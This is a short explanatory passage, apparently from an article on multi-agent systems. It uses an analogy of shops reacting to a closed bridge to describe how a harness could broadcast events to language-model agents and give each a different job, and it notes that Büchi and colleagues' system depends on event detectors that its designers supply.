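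Language-model agents work differently, but designers could build the same idea into a harness. When the bridge closes, ordinary code could put the news in every shop's context and give each shop a different job. The baker might book the boat, the bookseller ask when the bridge will reopen, and the grocer ration what is left. Every shop would then have the news, and they would not all rush for the same boat. However, Büchi and colleagues' system receives its events from a detector that the designers supply. The shops would still have to notice for themselves any event that nobody had written a detector for.
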